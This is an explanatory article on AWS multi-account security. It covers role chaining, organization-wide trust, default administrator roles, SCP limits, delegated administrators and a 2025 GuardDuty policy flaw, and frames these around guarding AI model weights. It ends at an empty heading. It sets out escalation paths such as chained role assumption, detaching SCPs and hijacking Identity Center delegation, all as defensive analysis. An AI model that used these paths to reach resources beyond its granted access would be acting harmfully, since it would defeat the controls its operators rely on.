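# Role chaining and organization-wide trust in multi-account cloud estates

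## Accounts, roles and trust: the background

Companies that rent computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, keep their machines, data and user identities in accounts. The near equivalents are subscriptions in Microsoft's Azure and projects in Google Cloud. One AWS account has no access to another unless someone grants it. Large customers run many accounts so that a break-in to one doesn't spread to the others. The accounts still have to work together, and they usually do so through roles. A role is an identity that a person or program can take on for a limited time, often in an account other than their own. Role chaining means using one role to take on the next. A chain can lead from a loosely guarded account into a closely guarded one, even if nobody decided that the first should have access to the second.

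### What an account isolates

AWS describes accounts as the "foundational security boundary" of its cloud. cloudonaut's *Use multiple AWS accounts but keep it simple* illustrates the value of that boundary with the example of a firm that runs the development and production versions of a web application in one account. The firm has to write a rule that development servers may use only the development storage, another that the development database accepts traffic only from development servers, another for the development load balancer, and then most of the same rules again for production. If it forgets one, the two environments are connected. With two accounts, the environments are separate from the start, because neither account can access the other's resources by default.

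Firms also split accounts for reasons that have little to do with intruders. AWS says separate accounts let a firm match costs to projects and make each project's usage limits easier to see and control. It also says a team with its own account can make decisions about it without having to deal with how another team secures its work. Audits are easier too, because the firm can show the auditor one account that holds a whole application.

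A firm normally groups its accounts into an organization, in which one account, the management account, creates the others, called member accounts, and sets policies for them. Each account it creates normally contains a default administrator role that the management account can assume. Access from one member account to another exists only if somebody sets it up, most often with a role.

### One role assumption, step by step

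In AWS, a principal is any identity that can make requests, such as a user, a role or a running workload. Unlike a user, a role has no password or permanent key. To use a role, a principal that has already proved its identity assumes it and gets temporary credentials. As AWS's *IAM roles* explains, the role's permissions policy lists what its holder may do, and its trust policy lists who may assume it and under what conditions.

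AWS gives an example with a development account, whose users include a group of Developers and a group of Testers, and a role named UpdateApp in a second account. The owner of UpdateApp writes a trust policy that names the development account, but an administrator of that account must also give the Developers permission to request the role. A developer can then send a request to the AWS Security Token Service, which checks it and returns temporary credentials. If a tester sends the same request, the service refuses it. The trust policy covers the tester's account, but no policy in that account gives the tester permission to request the role.

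Either account can therefore block a cross-account request. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* calls the caller's account the trusted account and the account with the resource the trusting account. AWS evaluates the request in each account and allows it only if both evaluations end in "Allow". The same rule applies when a caller accesses a resource directly, without changing roles. In the guide's example, a developer called Carlos tries to save a file to a storage bucket for logs in another account. The request fails in his own account because his role's policy explicitly denies him access to every log bucket. His next request, to the production bucket, succeeds because his role's policy allows it and the bucket's policy names his role.

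A successful role assumption returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token. According to AWS's *AssumeRole* reference page, the session lasts one hour by default, but the caller can request any duration from 15 minutes up to a maximum that the role's administrator sets at between 1 and 12 hours. The caller may also attach a policy that narrows the session's permissions, but cannot extend them beyond what the role allows.

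The role's permissions also replace the caller's rather than adding to them. AWS's *Grant a user permissions to switch roles* gives the example of a user who has permission to work with virtual servers and switches to a role without that permission. The user cannot work with the servers while using the role, but regains the original permissions on leaving it.

Roles work across accounts only within a single partition, AWS's term for a separate copy of its cloud with its own accounts and identities. No trust policy can override this limit. For example, according to AWS's *Cross account resource access in IAM*, neither roles nor resource policies can delegate access between a standard account in California and an account in AWS's China partition.

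### The looser rule inside one account

A role's trust policy can be enough to let a principal in the same account assume the role. A trust policy is a resource-based policy, meaning one attached to the resource being accessed, and within a single account such a policy can grant access by itself. The trust policy does this when it names the principal directly. If it names only the account, the principal also needs its own permission to assume the role.

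| Where the caller is | What the trust policy names | Does the caller also need its own permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Same account | That caller | No |
| Same account | The whole account | Yes |
| Another account | That caller | Yes |
| Another account | The whole account | Yes |

According to AWS (2025), a role's trust policy must explicitly allow the principal, even when both are in the same account. For most other resources in the same account, a grant in either the principal's policy or the resource's policy is enough. AWS also always denies requests by default, except those from the account's root user (the login with full access that comes with every account), and an explicit denial always overrides a grant.

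The first row of the table is awkward for defenders because a reviewer who reads only the permissions of users and workloads will miss every role that a trust policy directly allows them to assume. In practice, anyone who can edit an account's trust policies is also close to being able to use its roles. This is one reason to put sensitive resources in a separate account, where the stricter rule applies to callers from other accounts.

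### Trusting a whole account

The stricter rule depends on both owners making a real decision, but a common way of writing trust policies leaves the decision to one of them. A trust policy may name a single role in another account or the whole account. AWS writes the second form with the suffix "root", which covers every principal in the account, though a reader can easily take it to mean only the root user. AWS's *How to use trust policies with IAM roles* warns that this form might admit more principals than the policy's author intended, and recommends naming specific ones.

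Naming an account in a role's trust policy, in the words of AWS, "delegates authority to the account". An administrator in that account then chooses which of its users and roles can assume the role. The role's owner does not approve these choices and may not know about them. The administrator can also add users and roles later, so a contractor's login or an automated tool created three years after the trust was set up can assume the role as soon as an administrator in the trusted account gives it permission.

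That permission can be just as broad. An administrator can allow a user to assume one named role, or can put an asterisk in place of the role's name. AWS's guide to switching roles points out that the asterisk lets the user assume any role, in any account, whose trust policy names the user's account. This convenient default combines badly with another, which is to trust a whole account. Suppose a tool in a build account has had the asterisk permission for years, and this week a colleague in another department creates a role that trusts the build account. The tool can assume the new role at once, although neither administrator considered the tool and the role together.

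How much this matters depends on how well the trusted account is secured. Token Security's *Secure cross account access is tricky* observes that firms lock down management and production accounts but leave development and sandbox accounts with fewer restrictions, and that they should not try to secure all accounts equally. (Token Security sells identity security products, but this point does not depend on its authority.) A role in a production account that trusts a whole development account is therefore only about as safe as the development account's administration.

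When someone saves a trust policy that names a specific role, AWS converts the name to that role's unique internal ID to stop people from gaining privileges by recreating a trusted identity. If somebody deletes the role and creates another with the same name, the new role has a different ID and the policy does not admit it. An owner can easily lose this protection by expressing the same trust as a condition on the role's name. AWS does not convert names in conditions, so a recreated role still meets the condition.

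Other conditions can also narrow trust, some more effectively than others. A trust policy can require multi-factor authentication, which suits people better than unattended programs. It can require requests to come from a certain range of network addresses, but this restricts only where the caller assumes the role, and the credentials then work from elsewhere unless another policy prevents it. It can also require matching tags (labels on identities), but the protection then depends on who may set the tags. If an outside supplier serves many customers, the policy can require it to present an external ID, an agreed string that keeps one customer from tricking the supplier into using another customer's role. AWS does not treat the external ID as a secret.

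A condition can also require that the caller belong to the firm's own organization. This is a sound way to keep outsiders out, but every account in the organization meets the condition, whether it is used for testing or for payroll. AWS offers a narrower version that admits only accounts in a chosen branch of the organization.

### A chain of three roles

Suppose an organization has three accounts. Role A, in a build account, belongs to the servers that compile and test code. Role B, in a tooling account, deploys finished software. Role C, in a storage account, can read a set of valuable files. Role C's owner followed the advice and named only role B in the trust policy. Role B's owner was less careful and named the whole build account. Role A has permission to request role B, and role B has permission to request role C. Role A cannot request role C directly, because it has no permission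 to do so and role C's trust policy does not name it.

| Step | Credentials the caller presents | Trust policy that must admit it | What the new session can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Role A's | Role B's, which names the build account | Only what role B may do |
| B to C | Role B's | Role C's, which names role B | Only what role C may do |

At the second step, AWS evaluates role B's permissions and role C's trust policy, not role A's. This is correct behavior, since the request comes from a session of role B, but it lets an intruder on a build server read the files in the storage account even though no policy in any of the three accounts connects the server to those files. Role C's owner approved role B and may never have considered role A. To find role A, the owner would have to read role B's trust policy, which is in someone else's account and which someone else can change the day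 after the review.

A role's permissions replace the caller's only within each session, so this rule offers limited protection. A program that calls AWS directly can keep the credentials of all three roles and use whichever one a request needs. In effect, it can do anything that A, B or C may do, although no single request can combine their permissions.

Defenders therefore need to measure a principal's transitive reach, which is everything it can get to through any number of permitted steps. For role assumptions alone, the calculation starts with the set {A} and adds every role that a member of the set may assume, which gives {A, B}. This step repeats until there are no new roles to add, which gives {A, B, C}. Compromising A puts the permissions of every role in the final set at risk. Real cloud estates also contain other kinds of steps, such as permission to change the code that a more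 powerful role will run, and a full count has to include them.

AWS lets a caller set a source identity, a label such as a user name, so that a chain can be traced back to its start. The label stays with every later session in the chain and appears in the activity logs. A trust policy can require a source identity. The trust policy of each later role in the chain must also permit it, or the assumption fails. Without the label, an owner who looks at the storage account's logs sees a session of role B and has to go to the tooling account to find out who was behind it.

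When a person switches roles in the AWS web console, the console authorizes each switch with the credentials they first signed in with. Someone who has switched to role B and then tries role C therefore needs permission to enter role C directly with those original credentials. Chaining from A through B to C therefore mainly concerns programs and command-line users, including nearly all build systems.

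### What the one-hour limit does

AWS limits a chained session to one hour, even if the role's own settings allow longer, and a request for a longer session fails. AWS's support article *Can I increase the duration of the IAM role chaining session?* rules out an increase, but applies the limit only to the command line and the API. AWS's fuller guide, *Methods to assume a role*, also applies it to switching roles in the console.

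Under the limit, an intruder who steals only role B's or role C's credentials can use them for at most an hour. The limit does much less against someone who holds role A's credentials, because it caps the length of each session but not the number of sessions. While A's credentials remain valid, their holder can assume B again, and C from B, as often as needed. A first session that a user opens with ordinary credentials can last up to 12 hours if the role's settings allow. Whoever holds A's credentials can rebuild the chain every hour during that time, and the last sessions of B and C can continue after A's has expired.

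Servers are a harder case because AWS's computing services automatically renew the temporary credentials they supply to workloads, so a program always has a valid set. For a build server running as role A, the first link in the chain effectively never expires. An intruder who keeps access to that server can repeat the chain until someone notices the intrusion or removes one of the trusts.

### Limits from the organization

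Two other kinds of policy can override the permissions that owners of individual accounts grant. One of these, the service control policy (SCP), limits what principals in member accounts may do. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* states that this limit also applies to each member account's root user. An SCP grants no permissions, so a principal still needs an ordinary policy that allows the request.

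A resource control policy (RCP) limits who can use supported resources in member accounts, and how. It applies to the resources in the accounts where an administrator attaches it, so it also limits callers from other accounts.

### The question of model weights

The valuable files behind role C could be the weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that make up the trained system. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organization RAND, argues for guarding them because they are the product of the computing power, data and engineering that went into the model. It cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief who has the weights pays only the running cost and can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

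The idea of keeping weights in one guarded place comes from the same report. RAND drew on interviews with security and AI experts to describe five security levels, from protection against amateurs up to protection against the top operations of the most capable states. The second level is meant to stop most professional but opportunistic attackers. At that level, RAND advised developers to centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems, arguing that many other controls depend on this one. Researchers may copy weights to another server for convenience, and a security team cannot restrict or monitor a copy it does not know about. RAND also warned that one less secure copy is enough for a theft, however well the others are protected.

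The third level, meant to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders, limits weights to a small number of centrally managed locations. There can be separate copies for training, research and production if necessary, but staff cannot freely make more. RAND suggested that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. The experts disagreed about how far to cut access overall. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. For weights in a commercial cloud, RAND asked at this level for a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud. GovCloud is a separate partition, so roles in standard AWS accounts cannot assume roles there.

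Later proposals have kept the principle. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores a model's parameters. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest level into a first version of a standard for AI data centers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities, divided into strictly separate parts, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

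A company that keeps its weights in standard AWS accounts has a more modest option, which is to store them in a weight account, an account used for nothing else. This follows RAND's advice, but RAND wrote about systems and counted the people with access, while most of the identities that handle weights in a cloud are programs. Programs have to put new weights into the account and fetch them for use, and they run as roles that other accounts may be able to reach. The question is whether a weight account still protects the weights once every role chain from the build and tooling accounts counts as access. In the example above, the storage account's trust policy admits only one outside role, but role chaining lets a second one read the files too.

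## The default administrator role and the management account

People wrote every trust policy in the chain from the build server to the storage account, but AWS writes one itself whenever an organization creates an account. That policy lets the management account take full control of the new account. A company that creates a weight account in the usual way therefore starts with a path into it that the account's owner never chose.

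### How the role gets into an account

A user in the management account with permission to create member accounts does so by sending AWS a name for the new account and an email address for its root user. AWS's *CreateAccount* reference page explains that AWS then creates the account in the background and adds a role that principals in the management account can assume. The role is named OrganizationAccountAccessRole unless the user chooses another name.

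The role's permissions policy is AdministratorAccess, an AWS managed policy that gives complete control of the member account. Its trust policy names the whole management account, so AWS describes the policy's scope as all principals in that account. The management account's administrators decide which principals can assume the role, and the member account's owner has no part in that decision.

AWS's advice on how to write the permission varies. In its step-by-step guide, AWS tells the administrator to name the role in each member account, give the permission to a group of users, and optionally require multi-factor authentication or a certain range of network addresses. In a shorter overview of access to member accounts, AWS accepts an asterisk in place of specific names. A user whose permission contains the asterisk can enter the default role in every member account that has one, including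 accounts created later.

Accounts that join by invitation do not get the role, because AWS adds it when creating an account. If the company wants the role in an invited account, someone with sufficient rights there has to create it. AWS (2025) recommends giving it the same name and AdministratorAccess policy as the default role. It advises against requiring an external ID, since both accounts belong to one company, and leaves multi-factor authentication optional.

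A company could therefore keep the default role out of a weight account by opening the account separately and then inviting it to the organization. The management account would still have other ways to access the weight account, and a widely used AWS service requires an equivalent role before it will manage the account.

### Control Tower and Landing Zone Accelerator

That service is AWS Control Tower, which sets up accounts to a common standard and keeps them compliant with it. Control Tower requests new accounts the way an administrator would, but names the role AWSControlTowerExecution. According to AWS, Control Tower uses this role to prepare each account and apply its mandatory controls, a process that creates further roles for other services. A reviewer who searches an estate only for OrganizationAccountAccessRole will miss all of these roles.

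An existing account must have the AWSControlTowerExecution role before Control Tower can enroll it. AWS's *Prerequisites for enrollment* specifies that the role must have the AdministratorAccess policy and a trust policy that names the whole management account, so enrolling an invited account gives the management account the same access it would have if it had created the account.

| How the account joined | Administrator role that trusts the management account |
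|---|---|
| Created through AWS Organizations | OrganizationAccountAccessRole, or a name the company chose |
| Created through Control Tower | AWSControlTowerExecution |
| Invited | None, unless someone in the account adds one |
| Invited, then enrolled in Control Tower | AWSControlTowerExecution |

Owners of member accounts may find these roles hard to remove. AWS's *Mandatory controls* lists a control that prevents changes to the roles Control Tower created during setup. Another mandatory control, an SCP that protects Control Tower's configuration buckets, exempts AWSControlTowerExecution by name.

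Control Tower also creates a role chain by adding two more roles to each account it manages, one with administrator permissions and one for reading. Each trusts a single role in a central audit account, and only AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand, can assume the roles in the audit account. These trust policies are far narrower than the default role's, but AWS notes that the reading role lets the audit account read objects in storage buckets across the organization. Anyone who can change the code of a Lambda function that uses this chain may be able to read model weights stored in those buckets, unless another policy blocks the request. This path starts in the audit account, so an owner who studies only the management account will overlook it.

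Deployment tools rely on the same administrator roles. Landing Zone Accelerator, an AWS tool that sets up and configures resources across many accounts, runs through AWS CodeBuild, a service that builds and runs code. The tool needs an administrator role in every account it manages. AWS's *Administrative role* recommends AWSControlTowerExecution but also allows OrganizationAccountAccessRole or a custom role. For a custom role, the instructions describe a trust policy that lets the CodeBuild projects' role assume it, but the sample policy names the whole management account.

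With this tool, a build pipeline has administrator access to all the accounts it manages. People who can change the configuration that the pipeline deploys may not need a login to the management account, because the pipeline makes their changes with its own permissions. Independent review of each change before it runs closes much of this path. A count of who can reach the weights should also include the people who can approve changes or bypass the review.

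### When an SCP applies to the management account's users

Suppose the owner of a weight account keeps the default role but gets the company to attach an SCP that denies reads from the bucket with the weights. If a user in the management account assumes the role and tries to read a file from that bucket, AWS denies the request, even though the role has AdministratorAccess. The session belongs to a role in the member account, and SCPs limit every ordinary role there, whoever is using it.

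SCPs do not restrict the same user's requests from the management account itself. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* states that SCPs have no effect on users or roles in that account, even if an administrator attaches a policy to the entire organization. RCPs do not affect resources in the management account either, so neither kind of policy would protect a copy of the weights stored there.

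An administrator in the management account can also detach the SCP from the weight account and then use the default role without that limit. Turning off SCPs for the organization detaches all of them, and turning them back on does not reattach them. Every account starts again with only the default policy, which allows everything, until someone reattaches the old policies by hand. An intruder or a hurried administrator who briefly turns SCPs off can therefore leave accounts unprotected long after SCPs are back on.

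The SCP's effectiveness depends on how the company divides permissions inside the management account. If a support engineer can assume the default role but cannot change organization policies, the SCP protects against that engineer and anyone who steals the engineer's credentials. It gives no lasting protection against a full administrator, who can remove it.

### Ways in after the role is gone

Deleting the default role from a weight account removes the management account's simplest path into it, but the weight account is still not independent because the management account can create new access.

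One way to create the same role in many accounts is to use CloudFormation StackSets, an AWS feature that deploys resources across accounts. Wiz's *Using Service Control Policies to protect security baselines* describes using this method to install the role with which Wiz, a cloud security company, scans its customers' accounts. It also states that service control policies (SCPs) cannot restrict the deployment, because it runs through a service-linked role, a type of role that AWS reserves for its own services.

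IAM Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service, offers another way into member accounts. It lets staff use one company login for many accounts, and the management account can assign a person administrator permissions in any of them. In *AWS Organizations Defaults & Pivoting*, an article for security testers, Weston and Frichette call this a direct route into member accounts and note that it could work even for an invited account with no default role. According to AWS, once a company has given Control Tower access to the organization, the service can also create roles and read data in all accounts, including those the company never enrolled.

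The management account also has power over each member account's root user. According to AWS's *Updating the root user email address for a member account*, administrators with the right permission can change that user's email address centrally. AWS sends the confirmation code to the new address, so administrators do not need access to the old one. The password and multi-factor settings stay the same, but AWS warns that someone who controls both the email address and the account's contact phone number can get around multi-factor authentication.

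The management account can even close the weight account. AWS now gives organizations created in its web console after July 10, 2026 a service control policy that stops member accounts from closing themselves, but the management account can still close them.

The management account is the organization's root of trust because an intruder with full control of it can undo the protections that member accounts depend on. Even if a member account's owner removes roles, writes strict policies and reviews every trust relationship, the account is no safer than the management account, which someone else runs.

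### Short root sessions in member accounts

In AWS, only an account's root user could once fix some lockouts. The most common kind comes from a mistake in a bucket policy. An administrator tries to restrict a storage bucket but accidentally denies access to everyone, including administrators, so none of them can correct the policy. Fixing this required the root user's password and multi-factor device, so a company with hundreds of accounts had to store and protect hundreds of powerful logins.

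AWS's answer is centralized root access. Once an administrator has enabled it, the management account, or a member account it has designated as delegated administrator for this feature, can open a session as the root user of any member account. The caller needs explicit permission to use the AssumeRoot operation, which opens the session. Each session lasts at most 15 minutes and is limited to one of five tasks.

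| Task | What the session can do |
|---|---|
| Audit root credentials | Check whether the root user has a password, access keys, signing certificates or multi-factor devices |
| Delete root credentials | Remove the password, keys and certificates, and deactivate multi-factor devices |
| Allow password recovery | Make it possible to set a root password again |
| Unlock a bucket | Read, edit or delete the policy on a storage bucket |
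| Unlock a queue | View and delete the policy on a message queue |

These sessions are strictly limited compared with a normal root login. A session for unlocking a bucket cannot access root credentials, and none of the five tasks includes reading the files in a bucket or creating a role. Companies can narrow access further by allowing each caller only certain tasks. Some jobs still require a real root login, and the company must allow password recovery first. The sessions also cannot replace the root user of the management account, which must keep its own credentials.

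Even so, the unlocking task weakens a protection that a weight account's owner might rely on. An explicit denial in a bucket policy can keep out the account's own administrators as well as outsiders. AWS presents the task as a repair for a policy that denies everyone by mistake, but a root session can also use it to delete a denial that an owner wrote on purpose. The root session cannot then read the weights, but the default role can, because it has administrator permissions in the same account. Someone in the management account who may both open root sessions and assume the default role can therefore get past the bucket policy.

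Service control policies (SCPs) still apply during root sessions. A company can use one to stop the root user of the weight account from changing bucket policies. This would block a delegated administrator that cannot change SCPs, but the management account could remove the SCP first.

Password recovery also needs attention because it can lead to a root login with no time limit and no restriction to one task. In *Exploring AWS STS AssumeRoot*, DeJesus tested this for the security company Elastic in a practice environment, giving an imaginary intruder the credentials of a user with full administrator permissions. The root session alone was not enough because AWS does not let it set the root password directly. The intruder would also need access to the root user's mailbox to complete the reset. DeJesus knew of no real attack that had used the feature when he published. Because the test started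 with administrator credentials, it offers little evidence of how an intruder would get them. It does show that the mailbox is an important barrier, though a weaker one against someone who can also change the root user's email address. Companies should give permission to enable password recovery and permission to change that address to different people.

The feature probably still makes most organizations safer. After enabling it, a company can delete the root passwords and keys of all its member accounts, and new accounts start without any. An intruder then has far fewer permanent logins to steal. But the security of every member account's root user depends more on the central accounts that can open sessions.

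### Servers in the management account

AWS's *Best practices for the management account* advises companies to use that account only for tasks that require it and to keep their resources in other accounts, partly because SCPs do not apply to the management account. A web server or build machine there also gives intruders a target that may already hold useful credentials.

A growing share of companies do not follow this advice. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), published in November, found that 14% of organizations run virtual machines on EC2, AWS's main service for renting servers, in their management account, up from 9% in 2025. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security products, used data collected in September 2026 from a sample of thousands of its customers.

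The figure is a rough guide to AWS customers in general. Companies that pay for monitoring may be larger or more careful than the rest, and a change in Datadog's customer base could account for part of the increase. Datadog also does not explain how it counted these servers, or whether the percentage covers all the organizations in the sample or only those on AWS. The figure covers only EC2, so it leaves out companies that run only Lambda functions or CodeBuild projects in the management account, even though these can have equally powerful roles.

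Datadog warns that one compromised workload in the management account can expose the whole organization to compromise. The risk depends on the permissions of the server's role and on any other credentials an intruder finds on the machine. A server whose role can only write logs is much less dangerous than one that can assume the default role everywhere, and the 14% includes both. But a single permissions change can give the first server the same access as the second, and no SCP can prevent that change in the management account.

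The risk of a break-in has also grown. In the same study, Datadog found that the median cloud service had 16 serious known vulnerabilities in its third-party software in November 2026, up from 4 in February. A server that was a tolerable exception when its owner set it up may now be too risky.

### Recovery and exposure

The default role trusts the management account, so someone there can carry out a new account's initial setup without a permanent password. AWS creates no other users or roles for the customer in a new account. Without the default role, the only way in at first would be the root user, which AWS wants companies to avoid for everyday work. In an organization that has centralized root access, the root user of a new account has no password either.

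Recovery is the other main argument. Employees leave, mailboxes disappear, and an administrator can accidentally remove the permissions of everyone in an account. AWS defends the power to change root email addresses because a company may have lost both the original mailbox and the administrator credentials. AWS support's instructions for getting into a member account also rely on the default role. A company could lock itself out of its only copy of a model's weights, so a weight account needs some form of emergency access.

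Weston and Frichette point out that the default role trusts the whole management account and has AdministratorAccess, so anyone who compromises that account has a path to administrator control of every account created through it. They recommend keeping infrastructure out of the management account, restricting who can use it and monitoring that use. AWS gives much the same advice on the first two points.

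The strongest criticism is that the default access is too broad and lasts too long. Setup is short and emergencies are rare, but the role stays in the account indefinitely, with full permissions, for anyone the management account's administrators choose. AWS's need for central recovery does not justify that much access. After setup, a company can limit the trust policy to one emergency role, require multi-factor authentication, and set up an alert for each use. These changes preserve central recovery while shutting out most of the management account's users and programs. The company first has to check whether Control Tower or another deployment tool uses the role, because a narrower trust policy can stop that tool from working.

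No such change protects the weights from a full administrator of the management account. A company that applies RAND's limit of 20 people to a weight account has to count the management account's administrators toward that limit, along with anyone who can take over a program that runs in the management account with similar permissions.

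## Delegated administrator accounts and the GuardDuty policy flaw of 2025

Companies that keep everyday work out of the AWS management account can have a member account run single sign-on, deployments or security monitoring for the whole organization. That account becomes the delegated administrator, or delegate, for the service. Some delegates can do little more than read reports, but others can get into every other member account, including accounts whose owners don't know the delegate exists.

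### Trusted access and delegation

Many AWS services work within a single account until the management account turns on trusted access, which lets a service operate in all of the organization's accounts.

Trusted access gives power to a service, and delegation determines who else can direct that service. An administrator in the management account registers a member account as the delegate for one service, and principals in that account can then run the service for the whole organization. According to AWS's *register-delegated-administrator* reference page, those principals still need ordinary permissions to use the service, which the member account's own administrators can grant. Delegation therefore has the same weakness as a trust policy that names a whole account.

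Every delegate, whatever its service, also gets 24 read-only permissions, which AWS lists. They let it see all the organization's accounts and how the company groups them, read the organization's policies, and find out which accounts are delegates for which services. An ordinary member account can see only itself and the management account's number, as NetSPI found in a practice organization. A delegate's read-only permissions don't give it access to other accounts, but an intruder who takes over the delegate for a minor reporting service can learn which account holds the valuable data, which SCPs restrict it and which other accounts have power over it.

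AWS later added a separate kind of delegation that covers the organization's own policies instead of a service (AWS, 2022). The management account writes a resource-based delegation policy that lists member accounts and what each may do, such as create SCPs or attach them to accounts. The policy can limit a delegate to one type of policy or one branch of the organization. Wiz's *Use cases for Delegated Administrator for AWS Organizations* notes that a company cannot delegate these powers to an account outside the organization.

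A broad delegation of this kind is dangerous because it can include the rights to detach policies and turn off a whole policy type. A member account with those rights over SCPs can lift the limits on other accounts, much as the management account can. Some companies also wrote delegation policies that allow everything except a short list of exceptions. AWS has rejected new policies of this form since June 30, 2026, because they can grant unintended access. Existing ones still work, so companies have to find and rewrite them themselves.

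### Three delegates compared

The delegate for IAM Identity Center controls who can access which accounts. Identity Center grants access through permission sets, which are bundles of permissions that an administrator assigns to a person or group in a particular account. The delegate can create a permission set with full administrator rights and assign it to someone in any member account. The owner of that account doesn't have to approve the assignment or change a trust policy.

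A company can limit what individual administrators in the delegate may do. AWS's *Delegated administration* describes tagging permission sets and then letting each administrator assign only those with a certain tag, in listed accounts. This works well for dividing jobs among staff, but it does much less against an intruder with full administrator permissions in the delegate, because the restriction is part of the staff members' permission sets and does not apply to the account itself.

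The delegate for CloudFormation StackSets controls what gets deployed in member accounts through a role chain that AWS builds. When the delegate submits a template (a description of the resources it wants), a service role in the management account assumes an execution role in each target account and creates the resources there. AWS's *CloudFormationStackSetsOrgMemberServiceRolePolicy* shows that the execution role receives AdministratorAccess. The template can therefore create another role in the target account, with whatever permissions and trust policy the delegate chooses.

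AWS gives companies few ways to limit this. The management account cannot restrict a StackSets delegate to certain branches or operations, and an organization can have up to five such delegates. A deployment can also apply automatically to accounts that join later, so a new account may receive a role from a template written years earlier. Securosis' *Own (or PWN) the Org with CloudFormation StackSets* recommends treating StackSets as full administrator access to the organization.

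Securosis advises companies to use SCPs to protect critical resources from StackSets. Wiz says SCPs cannot restrict StackSets, but AWS's documentation supports Securosis on the main point. The service-linked role in a member account only sets up the execution role. AWS describes the execution role as a service role, and SCPs apply to service roles that are not service-linked. An SCP should therefore be able to stop the execution role from changing a protected resource, though it probably cannot stop AWS from creating the role. Companies should test this before relying on it and check that their SCPs do not exempt the execution role.

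IAM Access Analyzer gives its delegate far less power. The service examines policies and reports access that extends beyond a chosen zone of trust. The delegate can create and manage analyzers for the organization but cannot use them to enter an account or change a role.

Its reports can still help an intruder. NetSPI set up an organization in which one member account had a role that trusted every AWS account in the world, then ran an analyzer from another member account, the delegate. The analyzer reported the badly configured role even though the delegate had no access to the account containing it. The weakness was the role's trust policy, and a defender would want the same report to fix it. NetSPI's analyzer treated the whole organization as trusted and looked for trust that extended outside it, so an analyzer with that setting would not flag a storage role that trusts the company's own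 build account.

### What Zamir found

A delegate's power also makes the permission to register delegates valuable. In *Out of Sight, Beneath the Surface*, Ben Zamir (2025), a researcher at the security company Cymulate, found that permission where few reviewers would look for it, in the AmazonGuardDutyFullAccess policy. AWS provides this ready-made policy for people and programs that manage GuardDuty, its threat detection service.

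GuardDuty supports delegation, so its administrators have a good reason to register a delegate for it. AWS's *AmazonGuardDutyFullAccess* policy allowed this but did not limit the permission to GuardDuty. A holder of the policy in the management account could register any member account as the delegate for any service that supported delegation, including Identity Center. The same part of the policy also allowed the holder to turn on trusted access, again without limiting the permission to GuardDuty.

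To exploit the flaw, an intruder first needed control of a user or role with this policy in the management account, because no other account can register delegates. The intruder also needed a member account to register and a powerful service with room for another delegate. Zamir suggests that a sandbox account would be the easiest to take over, since companies often give people broad administrator access there for testing.

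He tried this in a practice organization with three active accounts. The imaginary intruder had administrator access to a member account called Workload1 and the keys of a management account user whose only policy was the GuardDuty one. Workload1 had no delegated powers and no connection to the rest of the organization. The intruder registered it as the delegate for Identity Center and could then create permission sets and change group membership from inside it. One existing group had administrator access to the management account, so adding an ordinary user to that group would give the user the same access.

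An intruder with full administrator credentials in the management account would not need the flaw. The GuardDuty user, however, had no permission to assume the default administrator role in member accounts or to change SCPs, and a reviewer who knew AWS well could reasonably have classed it as a monitoring account. The flaw gave this user a path to every member account without any change to those accounts' trust policies. A count of transitive reach that follows only role assumptions would miss that path.

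The number of companies exposed is unknown. AWS recommends running GuardDuty from a delegated administrator account, which should make the dangerous combination uncommon. But Zamir points out that companies also create GuardDuty identities for outside monitoring and response products, which usually need programmatic keys that can leak. AWS told Cymulate that the problem arose "under a very limited set of circumstances" and that it had notified all affected customers. Cymulate sells attack simulations, including one of this attack, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but AWS changed the policy in response to the finding.

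### How far a delegate can reach into the management account

Zamir writes that a delegate for Identity Center could raise its own access in every account in the organization. AWS's documentation supports this for member accounts but not fully for the management account, where the delegate cannot change permission sets in use or give a user or group new access. The study does not mention this limit.

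Despite this limit, the delegate can still change the users and groups that already have access. AWS warns that if a group has access to the management account, anyone who controls the group's membership can affect who enters that account. Zamir's test used this setup.

| Change affecting access to the management account | Can an Identity Center delegate make it? |
|---|---|
| Edit a permission set in use there | No |
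| Assign a new user or group to the account | No |
| Add a user to a group that already has access | Yes, unless another policy prevents it |
| Reset the password of a user who already has access | Yes, if Identity Center stores the user and no other policy prevents it |

When it introduced delegation for Identity Center, AWS (2022) stated that a delegate could not manage access to the management account and recommended granting that access to groups. AWS now recommends assigning each user directly instead. A company that followed the 2022 advice and never checked for updates could have the same weakness as Zamir's practice organization.

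Direct assignment stops a delegate from gaining access through groups, but if Identity Center itself stores the company's users, a delegate that can reset an administrator's password may still be able to sign in as that person. Multi-factor authentication may protect less than usual, since AWS also lets the delegate configure it.

Companies that keep their users in an outside directory, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID, are somewhat better protected, because the directory overwrites unauthorized group changes when it next synchronizes with Identity Center. An intruder could still use the access until then, so AWS suggests an SCP that stops administrators in the delegated account from adding users to groups. It also suggests an SCP that blocks new tokens for the synchronization connection, because anyone holding one could change users and groups as if they were the directory.

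For users stored in Identity Center, AWS prefers to put similar restrictions in the administrators' own permission sets. Those restrictions would not have stopped the intruder in Zamir's test, who was already an administrator of an account nobody had intended as a delegate. An SCP on every member account would cover that case, provided it exempts whatever process the company uses to manage its groups.

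StackSets offers no such way into the management account because, as Zamir's study and AWS both say, CloudFormation does not deploy to it. Zamir advises companies to register well-protected accounts as delegates for Identity Center and StackSets, even if they do not plan to use them, because each service accepts only one. This works for Identity Center, which CloudQuery, a cloud software company, also describes as limited to one delegate. The original GuardDuty policy did not allow its holder to remove an existing delegate, so a registered account would have blocked the attack through Identity Center. But according to AWS, StackSets accepts up to five delegates, so registering one account leaves four places open to an attacker.

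### AWS's correction

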